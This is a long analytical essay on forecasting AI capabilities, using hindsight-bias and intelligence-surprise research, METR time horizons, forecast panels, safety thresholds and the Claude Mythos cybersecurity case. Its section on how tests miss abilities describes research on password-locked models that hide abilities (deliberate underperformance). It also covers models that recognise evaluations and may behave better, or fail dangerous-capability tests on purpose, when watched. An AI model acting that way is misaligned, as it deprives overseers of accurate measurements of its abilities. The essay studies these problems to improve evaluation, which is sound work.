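Replications of the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failures and one success. The success, with 890 participants, found a fairly large effect in the second experiment. Both failures came from studies that also investigated depressive symptoms. Fischhoff's own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), cites evidence of the bias in many other settings and reports that warning people about it has no discernible effect on it. Helping them reconstruct what they knew at the time might work better, which is a reason to trust dated forecasts more than an investigator's promise to be fair.

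The bias can also mislead the experts themselves. Those who wrongly remember half expecting GPT-3 have little reason to revise the beliefs that made it a surprise.

### Betts on inevitable failure

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that reorganizing intelligence services cannot prevent major failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, people judge it with mixed feelings, and reforms decay. The usual remedies also create new problems. For example, issuing more warnings produces more false alarms. Israel's military chief of staff, David Elazar, took the threat of war seriously in May 1973, and no war came. He later complained that he had therefore lost the credibility to argue with his intelligence officers in October.

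In his notes, Betts tells the story of a researcher who worked in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues predicted war and he denied it, and he reputedly boasted, "I was only wrong twice." He was right about 96 percent of the time but missed both world wars. In 2019, a skeptic who had dismissed every AI breakthrough since the 1950s would have had a similarly impressive record, but that record would have been of little use in predicting GPT-3.

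*Enemies of Intelligence* (Dujmovic, 2007), a review of a later book by Betts, lists the obstacles he identified, which were foreign adversaries, faulty organizations, and the inherent limits of human thinking and intelligence work. Betts thought that better procedures helped only slightly, because "cognition cannot be altered by legislation". He also pointed out that analysts can be wrong for the right reasons. The GPT-3 case had no foreign adversary, so a defense of the experts based on Betts's argument has to rely mostly on the inherent limits.

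Another reason some surprises persist, which the historian Michael Handel identified, is that the riskier an attack looks, the less the victim expects it, which makes it less risky (*Michael Handel, October 7, and the Theory of Surprise*, Military Strategy Magazine). Something similar can happen without an attacker, because people prepare for the developments they think likely and tend to be caught unprepared by those that looked far-fetched.

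Betts argues that intelligence failures in general are inevitable, but whether experts could have foreseen GPT-3 depends on the details of that case. Some ships will inevitably sink, but that doesn't excuse the captain of a particular one. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws from Betts's work the paradox that accurate signals always exist before a major failure, and yet failures are inevitable. If both are true, investigators will find signals before avoidable and unavoidable failures alike, so finding old signals doesn't settle whether this surprise could have been avoided.

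In *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, published in 2024 by the Israeli security institute INSS, Azar Gat lists 13 wars, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. By his count, they include every twentieth-century attempt to open a war with a surprise attack, and every attempt worked. Gat still thinks warning is useful, because it is a matter of degree. In 1973 Israeli intelligence did not expect Syria to attack, but its reports of Syrian deployments led the army to increase its tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177. Gat believes these reinforcements saved the Golan.

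Barnea (2025), in *Strategic Surprise*, replied with cases in which intelligence services gave warning. In 2022 the United States and Britain told Ukraine's leaders the planned date of the Russian invasion. Barnea also writes that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, predicted the Shah's fall a year ahead, which gave Israel time to stockpile oil. But Bar counts Israel among the countries the Iranian revolution took by surprise.

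The most useful reply to Betts is *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (Dahl, 2013), which compares failures to prevent attacks with successes. A study of failures alone can't show what they lacked. Dahl found that success depended less on imagination or better analysis than on precise, tactical intelligence and leaders willing to act on it. For language models, the nearest equivalent to precise intelligence would have been measurements of a particular ability in models of several sizes.

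### Three things to foresee

The claim that experts should have known can refer to at least three forecasts, which differed in difficulty. The easiest was that larger models would predict text better. Anyone could have made this forecast from January 2020 onward by extending the published scaling law, although even Gwern doubted the curve would hold as far as GPT-3.

The second forecast was that a text predictor would become broadly capable at *some* size. Besides the argument in the GPT-2 paper, research on reinforcement learning offered a hint. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, whose team found that networks with memory learned how to learn when trained on a series of related tasks. "It's something that just happens," he said, whatever the design. Web text also contains a vast number of related tasks, so a reader might have expected few-shot learning from a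 large enough text predictor. But the size needed could have been anywhere from ten to a million times GPT-2's, which is too wide a range for a government to plan around.

The hardest thing to forecast was which abilities would appear and when. Gwern, writing in 2020, knew of nobody who had made a numerical forecast of this.

Gwern later argued about this online with a defender of Paul Christiano's approach to forecasting. Christiano, who was at OpenAI while it developed the early GPT models, generally favors extending existing trends. The defender claimed that a competent observer in 2018 could have extended the trend in scores on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, and predicted a model with roughly GPT-3's score, though perhaps arriving a little later than GPT-3 did. Gwern asked who had said in 2018 that a model of 1.5 billion parameters would behave like GPT-2, and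 that a model ten times larger would learn from examples in the prompt. The defender could not name anyone, but thought this was a much more specific question than whether the score was predictable.

Another participant used the game of Go to explain the gap between them. Go players have numerical ratings, so a forecaster can plot the ratings of Go programs over time and estimate when they will start to beat human professionals. Penn Treebank scores also followed a trend, but nobody knew what score a model would need before people would pay to use it.

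The defender also objected that a missing prediction refutes a method only if its followers had tried to make one. Another participant replied that predicting a model's abilities from its size would be enormously valuable, so the lack of attempts suggests people found it too hard. That seems right about 2018 but less convincing about the year after GPT-2, when hardly anyone had tried the obvious experiments.

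### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones don't, and extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got fewer than one in ten three-digit additions right, while the full model, about 13 times larger, got 80 percent right.

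Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the scoring. More than 92 percent of the apparent cases on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, used one of two measures that give no partial credit.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10.

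| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A researcher who gave the first model 100 questions would probably see no correct answers and conclude that it lacked the ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3 models improved gradually with size.

nost had made a related argument in 2021, that larger models mostly "de-noise" abilities that small ones already have. The table shows how much that can matter. Someone who needs sums done can use a model that is right 90 percent of the time, with some checking, but has no use for one that is right once in a thousand tries. The scoring explains where the jump comes from, and the jump is still real for the user.

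Forecasters in 2019 would therefore have done better to track accuracy per token than accuracy on whole answers. They would still have needed to know how much larger a model must be to raise its accuracy per token from 50 to 90 percent, and a smooth curve through a few small models can continue in many ways. Errors are also not really independent, because a model that learns to carry digits will stop making a whole group of mistakes at once.

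Some sudden jumps in ability may remain even when the scoring changes. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on certain tasks models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a particular level, even under a measure that gave partial credit. Forecasters could use that level to predict when an ability will appear, but researchers can find it only after some model has crossed it.

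Researchers have since become better at predicting abilities from smaller models. While GPT-4 was still training, OpenAI recorded predictions of how well it would solve a set of coding problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The predictions were accurate for most of the problems. But models had been getting worse at judging whether a bet was wise regardless of its outcome as they grew larger, until GPT-4 got nearly every question right. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. In some cases this let them predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, so even this method might not have predicted GPT-3's abilities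 from GPT-2.

Research from 2025 gives mixed evidence on whether task scores can be predicted from scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho) reviewed earlier results and found that scores followed a simple trend in only 39 percent of cases. Small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. That December, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Jakub Krajewski and colleagues) reported that a simple formula described accuracy on several popular benchmarks for models of up to 17 billion parameters. The study kept the ratio of training text to parameters fixed, which may explain part of its success. All of these methods also require researchers to choose a test beforehand, so they cannot predict an ability that nobody has thought of measuring.

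### The people who did better

OpenAI's early advocates of scaling are the most obvious people to credit with foresight. One participant in the exchange with Gwern suggested that OpenAI had made a prediction of a sort by spending heavily on a bigger model. But the spending doesn't show how likely OpenAI thought success was, since spending $5 million on a 10 percent chance of success makes sense if success would be worth more than $50 million.

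In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo wrote the story more than a year after GPT-3 came out, so it bears on whether people could have foreseen ChatGPT and what followed.

| Year | Kokotajlo's story in 2021 | What happened |
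|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Revenue covers training costs, which exceed $100 million | Both happened |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chip restrictions | This began in 2022 |
| 2024 | No substantially bigger models | Companies trained some |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases | It got worse |
| 2025 | Progress comes from running models longer, in organized groups | Broadly right |
| 2025 | Agents come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy | Agents came from training on mathematics, coding and web research |
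| 2026 | AI assistants finally become useful | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | More than a billion do |
| 2026 | AI propaganda and censorship split the internet along political lines | Mostly did not happen |

Kokotajlo wrote the most plausible account of the next year he could think of, took it as given, and then did the same for the year after. He asked what the obvious next step was for existing technology. A text predictor could become a chatbot, a chatbot could write notes to itself before answering, and several such models could check one another's work. He projected the size of future models by extending trends that Cotra had studied. He says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

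The scoring was informal. Kokotajlo judged his own essay with a sympathetic interviewer, and he admits that what he wrote about chip factories wasn't quantitative enough to judge properly. Selection is the bigger problem. If 100 people each published a story with a 5 percent chance of looking this good by luck, the chance that at least one story would look that good is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99 percent, and interviewers would then seek out its author.

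There is also some evidence that his method helped. Most of his correct predictions were about how the technology would develop, which his question about the next step was suited to answer, while most of his wrong ones were about politics, factories and the particular way companies would train agents. Pure luck would probably have spread the correct predictions more evenly, though with so few predictions the pattern is only suggestive. *AI 2027* will be a better test, because he published it before anyone knew how accurate the first essay would look in 2026.

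People who were right about one bold idea have often been wrong about another. Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI when it built GPT-3 and later co-founded Anthropic. Kokotajlo says Amodei and several others at the two companies were too bullish in expecting artificial general intelligence by now, although he thinks far more people dismissed the idea for years. Hinton, who was right about language in 2018, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ them. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

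With the machine-translation pioneers of 1954 and Simon's forecast of 1965, that makes five prominent failures. The similarly bold successes described here are OpenAI's bet, Hinton's lecture and Kokotajlo's essay. These counts don't give a real success rate, because other examples would change them and nobody kept a list of every bold AI forecast at the time. They do show that boldness alone can't explain the successes. The OpenAI team and Kokotajlo both reasoned from measurements of existing models, or at least from what those models could already do.

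### Which part was avoidable

Specialists could have avoided treating generality as a negligible possibility. The earlier calculation, which took a researcher to between 39 and 49 percent by early 2020, assumed that GPT-2's results were two to three times as likely if generality was coming as they were otherwise. That ratio is a relevance judgment by someone who knows the outcome, the kind Fischhoff found unreliable. If the true ratio was only 1.5, the same researcher would have moved from 24 to about 32 percent, which is still a serious possibility. The verdict would be too harsh if GPT-2's scores had no diagnostic value, for instance if many earlier systems had shown the same weak but rising scores on tasks they had not been trained on and then stopped improving.

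Outsiders could not have predicted in 2019 that GPT-3 would be able to add three-digit numbers or write usable prose on request. They had no method for making such predictions, and the methods researchers have developed since then don't work reliably across such a large increase in model size. OpenAI might have predicted these abilities a little better if it had tested its smaller models and given partial credit for partly correct answers.

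The surprise looks most avoidable for governments. From June 2020, 29 months before ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI let selected outsiders use GPT-3, so governments no longer had to predict whether a general language model was possible. An official who spent a few afternoons with it would have seen one program attempt dozens of unrelated jobs, many of them badly, and could have asked what would happen when it did them well. This assessment would change if records showed that officials did try GPT-3 and had good reason to think its errors would last.

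## Forecasts, measurements and alarm thresholds

An official who tried GPT-3 in 2020 would have had little to compare it with. Hardly anyone had recorded a forecast of what a text predictor could do, and no government had decided in advance which results would warrant action. Forecasters, testing organizations and AI companies have since developed methods for doing both, and a few of these methods have a track record.

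### Forecast panels

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year monthly survey that asks computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public for numerical forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as mapping what these groups believe and why. Because the answers are dated, hindsight can't alter them, and an investigator can see roughly when opinion changed. The surveys of machine-learning researchers were too infrequent to show this.

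A question from spring 2026 gives an early idea of the panel's accuracy. Panelists forecast the 80 percent time horizon, the length of software task, in expert working time, that a model completes four times out of five. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures it. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

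The forecasts were reasonable given the long-run trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which is the rate that Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). But progress had sped up. Even if the horizon had returned to doubling every seven months after 8 May, it would have reached about 6.7 hours by the end of December, roughly twice what the panel expected.

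The panel's biggest questions are harder to score. In one, panelists estimate the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert puts this at 80 percent and, if it happens, expects it by 2050. The question includes a fairly strict definition, but the panel itself decides whether a system meets it, so a mistaken assumption shared across the field could distort both the forecast and the verdict.

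A similar question caused a mistake in LEAP's first report. The question asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute presented the average answers as the probabilities of those outcomes. These can differ a lot, because a panelist might be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid. After readers objected, the institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

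The panelists' written reasons matter as much as their numbers. In another survey, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI systems would beat a benchmark based on superforecasters' accuracy, while the median expert expected this by 2030. The institute's summary called the superforecasters the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that many of them thought the milestone would mean little, since the benchmark has many questions about sports, weather and finance, where access to data helps a machine. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has an interest in this reading, but the institute's full report contains the same reservations, which an official who saw only the summary would have missed.

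AI systems may soon make such panels much cheaper. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes paying $8 for a forecast that took five minutes. A ministry could ask for thousands of such forecasts a month.

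It is less clear that they would help with an event like GPT-3. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Alexander notes that there is little evidence on how AI forecasters handle long-term or very strange events. When two of them gave a treaty he supports a 1 to 2 percent chance, he decided the question was probably outside their competence. He may be right, but a skeptic of scaling could have dismissed an unwelcome forecast in 2019 in the same way.

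A panel, whether human or automated, can answer only the questions it is given. LEAP's organizers have tried to ask about consequences as well as test scores. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey on how AI might speed up AI research. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later one on losses from cybercrime and when a major government would restrict the release of a model. This seems a sensible response, since forecasters had earlier predicted benchmark results better than revenue.

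### Time horizons and capability indices

Before GPT-3, researchers tracked perplexity, which told a planner nothing about how much work a model could do. METR's time horizon uses hours of human labor instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. The curve has the form

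p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the model should complete 80 percent of 3-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, since models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's success can also vary a lot among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

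In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had added longer tasks because METR's previous set could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. On the new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

Cotra, who now works at METR, had tried to predict this. In January she extended the existing trend, adjusted it slightly upwards, and forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, more than twice the previous record. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. If the old and new tasks are comparable, the November result suggests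 that her first forecast was about right and her correction was an overreaction. They may not be, since the new tasks are harder. But the episode shows how hard it is to interpret a single measurement. Cotra noted that the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A plan that begins when models reach a horizon of, say, 40 hours therefore depends on the less reliable figure.

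Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An analyst who extrapolates from progress in the 2-to-30-minute range may expect the next tenfold increase too soon.

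There is also good reason to doubt that the trend applies to all kinds of work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of several tasks METR added to test judgment. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons that others had estimated from benchmark scores. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. This comparison is evidence against those estimates more than against METR's measurements, and METR already warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs. Still, an official who read "27 hours" as "three days of an employee's work" would be badly misled.

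Any one benchmark also becomes useless once models score near the top, so Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model that together explain the observed scores, so models that never took the same test can be placed on one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on this index and on other measures since 2024, when companies released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. It adds that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

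An index can give earlier warning when outsiders apply it to models a company has not released. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR's report on Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The report found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted parts of the report.

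An index, like the loss in a scaling law, is an average and doesn't show which ability will come next. It can also overstate a model's ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organization expects of its employees.

### Tests tied to thresholds

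A forecast or a trend line doesn't commit anyone to act. The CIA analysts of 1973 saw each sign they had been waiting for, and then waited for another. AI companies' safety frameworks are meant to prevent this kind of delay. The company names a dangerous capability, describes the level that would worry it, tests its models, and promises to add safeguards when a model reaches that level.

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated each of four areas of risk as low, medium, high or critical. Respondents to the AI Digest survey of early 2025 also estimated how likely each rating was to rise during the year. Epoch AI reports the results.

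| Risk area | Change in rating | Median forecast | Happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Category removed |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

The forecasters did worst on weapons. A model could reach the high rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a known one. Many participants argued that new threats were unlikely, and they seem to have been right. But they overlooked the second criterion or doubted that a model would meet it, and Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 had done so.

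The persuasion row shows a more basic weakness. OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so nobody will know whether a model would have reached its alarm threshold. Warning indicators are supposed to stop people from explaining away unwelcome evidence, but a company can still do so if it writes its own thresholds, runs the tests and can delete a category.

Outside testers reduce this problem but don't remove it. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, under an unpaid agreement. It concluded that the model was substantially better than an earlier one on tasks with checkable answers but probably could not fully automate AI research. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic itself, through a questionnaire and an interview. METR published its 23 September observations on 9 November,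 nearly seven weeks later.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Someone also has to decide how sensitive an alarm should be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI abilities jump unexpectedly in 10 percent of quarters. An alarm based on tests and trends catches 80 percent of the jumps but also goes off in 15 percent of the quarters without one.

Over 200 quarters there would be 20 jumps and 180 quiet quarters. The alarm would sound before 16 of the jumps and in 27 of the quiet quarters, or 43 times in all, so 37 percent of alarms would precede a jump. Most alarms would be false even though the detector is fairly good, because quiet quarters are much more common than jumps.

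A stricter alarm might catch 60 percent of the jumps and go off in only 5 percent of the quiet quarters. It would go off 21 times and be correct 12 times, so an alarm would mean a 57 percent chance of a jump. But it would miss 8 jumps instead of 4.

The better choice depends on costs. Suppose preparing for one quarter costs the government *P*, being unprepared for a jump costs it *L*, and preparation prevents the whole loss. Acting on an alarm is then worthwhile if the chance of a jump is greater than *P*/*L*. Over the 200 quarters, acting on every alarm costs 43*P* + 4*L* with the first alarm and 21*P* + 8*L* with the stricter one, so the first costs less if *L* is more than 5.5 times *P*. The same arithmetic shows when it would be cheaper to ignore alarms or to stay prepared all the time.

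| Policy | Quarters of preparation | Jumps missed | Cheapest when *L* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | 0 | 20 | Below 1.75 × *P* |
| Act on the stricter alarm | 21 | 8 | 1.75 to 5.5 × *P* |
| Act on the looser alarm | 43 | 4 | 5.5 to about 39 × *P* |
| Always stay prepared | 200 | 0 | Above about 39 × *P* |

A government can set different alarm thresholds for different responses. A weak alarm should be enough to have a few specialists test a model for a week, because the burden is small. Delaying a product that millions of people want is a much larger burden and calls for stronger evidence, which the specialists' tests might supply.

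The calculation leaves out the damage that false alarms do to later warnings, as Israel's chief of staff found after May 1973. It also treats the detection rates as known. Two hundred quarters is 50 years. A program with five years of records would have seen about two jumps, too few to distinguish an alarm that catches 80 percent of jumps from one that catches 40 percent. In practice officials have to guess these rates, so the table is mainly useful for showing which guesses affect the decision.

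### Claude Mythos Preview

The most informative recent test of these practices came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations, with up to $100 million in credits, so they could secure their own software through a program called Project Glasswing.

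Observers disagreed for two months about whether there had really been a leap. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into an index and fitted a straight line to progress since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this good at exploitation would have been expected around November 2026, though a date as early as July or as late as the following May also fits the data. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the line.

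The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 large organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and produced four false positives in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned.

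In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argued that the model did not break the trend, given the time that had passed and Anthropic's renewed ability to build larger models. But he considered that ability effectively a trend break. His view is compatible with Epoch AI's, because a model can be ahead of a trend over time and still on a trend over size. The relevant trend for a defender who needs to know when to have software patched is the one over time.

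Anthropic had the earliest warning because it had tested Claude Mythos Preview internally. Its partners in Project Glasswing were next, with about two months before Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, in June. The British government was better placed than most because its AI Security Institute had been testing models' hacking ability since 2023. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

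Other governments had public clues. More than three months before the announcement, the best score on the Cybench security tasks was already far above the AI Digest forecast. Yet officials in several countries hurried to assess the risk to banks, and by early May the White House was considering rules on releasing new models, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Isaac Evans, head of a software security firm, told the journal there was "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". Early users also found that the model needed skilled people to direct it and check its work, according to Axios's *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

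For specialists this was at most a situational surprise. They knew that hacking ability was rising and had tests for it, but they misjudged the timing by some months. The safeguards worked reasonably well, in that Anthropic noticed the ability before general release and gave defenders a head start. That outcome depended on a decision Anthropic was free to make differently. This diagnosis would be wrong if Anthropic had been as unprepared as everyone else and had discovered the ability only by chance.

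### How tests miss abilities

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked similar at first because several of the benchmarks people used to compare them were nearly saturated. Newer, harder tests of exploitation later revealed the gap. A benchmark may stop being informative well below 100 percent, because faulty questions can make a perfect score impossible. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Testers therefore need to build the next benchmark while models are still failing the current one, even though the work seems least urgent then.

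A low score can also result from a poor prompt. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 a set of arithmetic word problems, and it solved 17.7 percent. When they added one short sentence telling it to reason in steps, it solved 78.7 percent. The model was the same, so testers would have wrongly placed it below any threshold between those two scores until someone thought of adding the sentence.

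Further training is a more dependable way to find out what a model can do. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password, then trying to recover the hidden ability without it. Training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the ability. Training was less reliable without good demonstrations, which is a serious limitation for dangerous tasks that no person has ever done.

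A related difficulty is that models can recognize tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts of tests and of real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reports more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated.

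A model may act better when it thinks someone is checking, which matters most for tests of how it behaves. Tests of ability are partly protected, because a model can fail on purpose but can't fake a working exploit. A result above a threshold is therefore much stronger evidence of ability than a result below it is of inability. Company frameworks tend to rely on the weaker evidence, since they require no new safeguards for a model that stays below the threshold. There is little evidence that models have deliberately failed dangerous-capability tests on a large scale, but testers who look only at the scores would have trouble noticing if they had.

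In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that threshold tests would detect a step change in advance.

His doubt seems justified. Testers can check in minutes whether a model has broken into a practice computer, but they can't ethically build a new pathogen to see whether a model's instructions work. They have to use substitutes such as written questions, expert opinion and harmless laboratory tasks, and these can disagree. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 beginners worked in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The result is reassuring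 about the models used in the trial, but companies had replaced them by the time it was published. A step change would probably show up first in the quick written tests, where models already do well and further improvement is hard to see.

### Probing without a list

Panels, trend lines and threshold tests all start from abilities that somebody has already thought of. The GPT-3 paper reported results on dozens of tasks, but writing software wasn't among them. In July 2020, about a month after OpenAI began giving outsiders access, the developer Sharif Shameem showed GPT-3 writing code for web pages from plain-English descriptions. He was trying something he wanted to use rather than checking a list of abilities.

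Testers can do this deliberately by giving a new model to people with varied jobs, letting them try whatever they like, and turning any repeatable surprise into a proper test. Project Glasswing did some of this as a side effect. Engineers at Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks reported that Mythos Preview could chain several minor flaws into a serious attack. Users also found that it raised relatively few false alarms, which saves security teams a lot of time. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws lies largely in practical qualities like these, which it learned about mostly from users' reports.

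Automating the search would make it take less work. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune, 2025) proposed a method in which one model invents tasks for another and looks for surprising successes and failures. The method produced thousands of tasks. But when METR asked models in 2026 to design new evaluations for its researchers, its staff found none of them useful. Models that are poor at judging which tests are worth running may generate many tasks and still miss the important one.

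The evidence for open-ended probing is mostly anecdotal, and people are more likely to remember the users who found something than the many who didn't. A fair trial would give two teams the same new model and the same number of hours, give only one of them a standard list of tests, and compare what they found. If the team without the list rarely found anything the other had missed, the case for probing would be weak. Even if probing works, it can begin only once a model exists, so the warning time is limited to how long the company waits before release.

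## Dissent, disclosure and preparation

A company that discovers an unexpected ability in a model before release still has to tell someone who will take the warning seriously and can act on it. Intelligence services have been trying to arrange this for decades. Psychologists have tested some of these services' methods in experiments, and one method was tested in a real emergency in Israel in 2023.

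### Devil's advocates

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a group's view, whether or not they believe the argument. The Catholic Church used one for centuries to argue against proposed saints, and American and Israeli intelligence have had units that do something similar. Langan Riekhof and Lin want policymakers to have one too. This advocate would press leaders to prepare for events that seem unlikely, which might help even if nobody's forecast changed. They cite precedents, including a fictional one from a zombie film, but no trials of whether the idea works.

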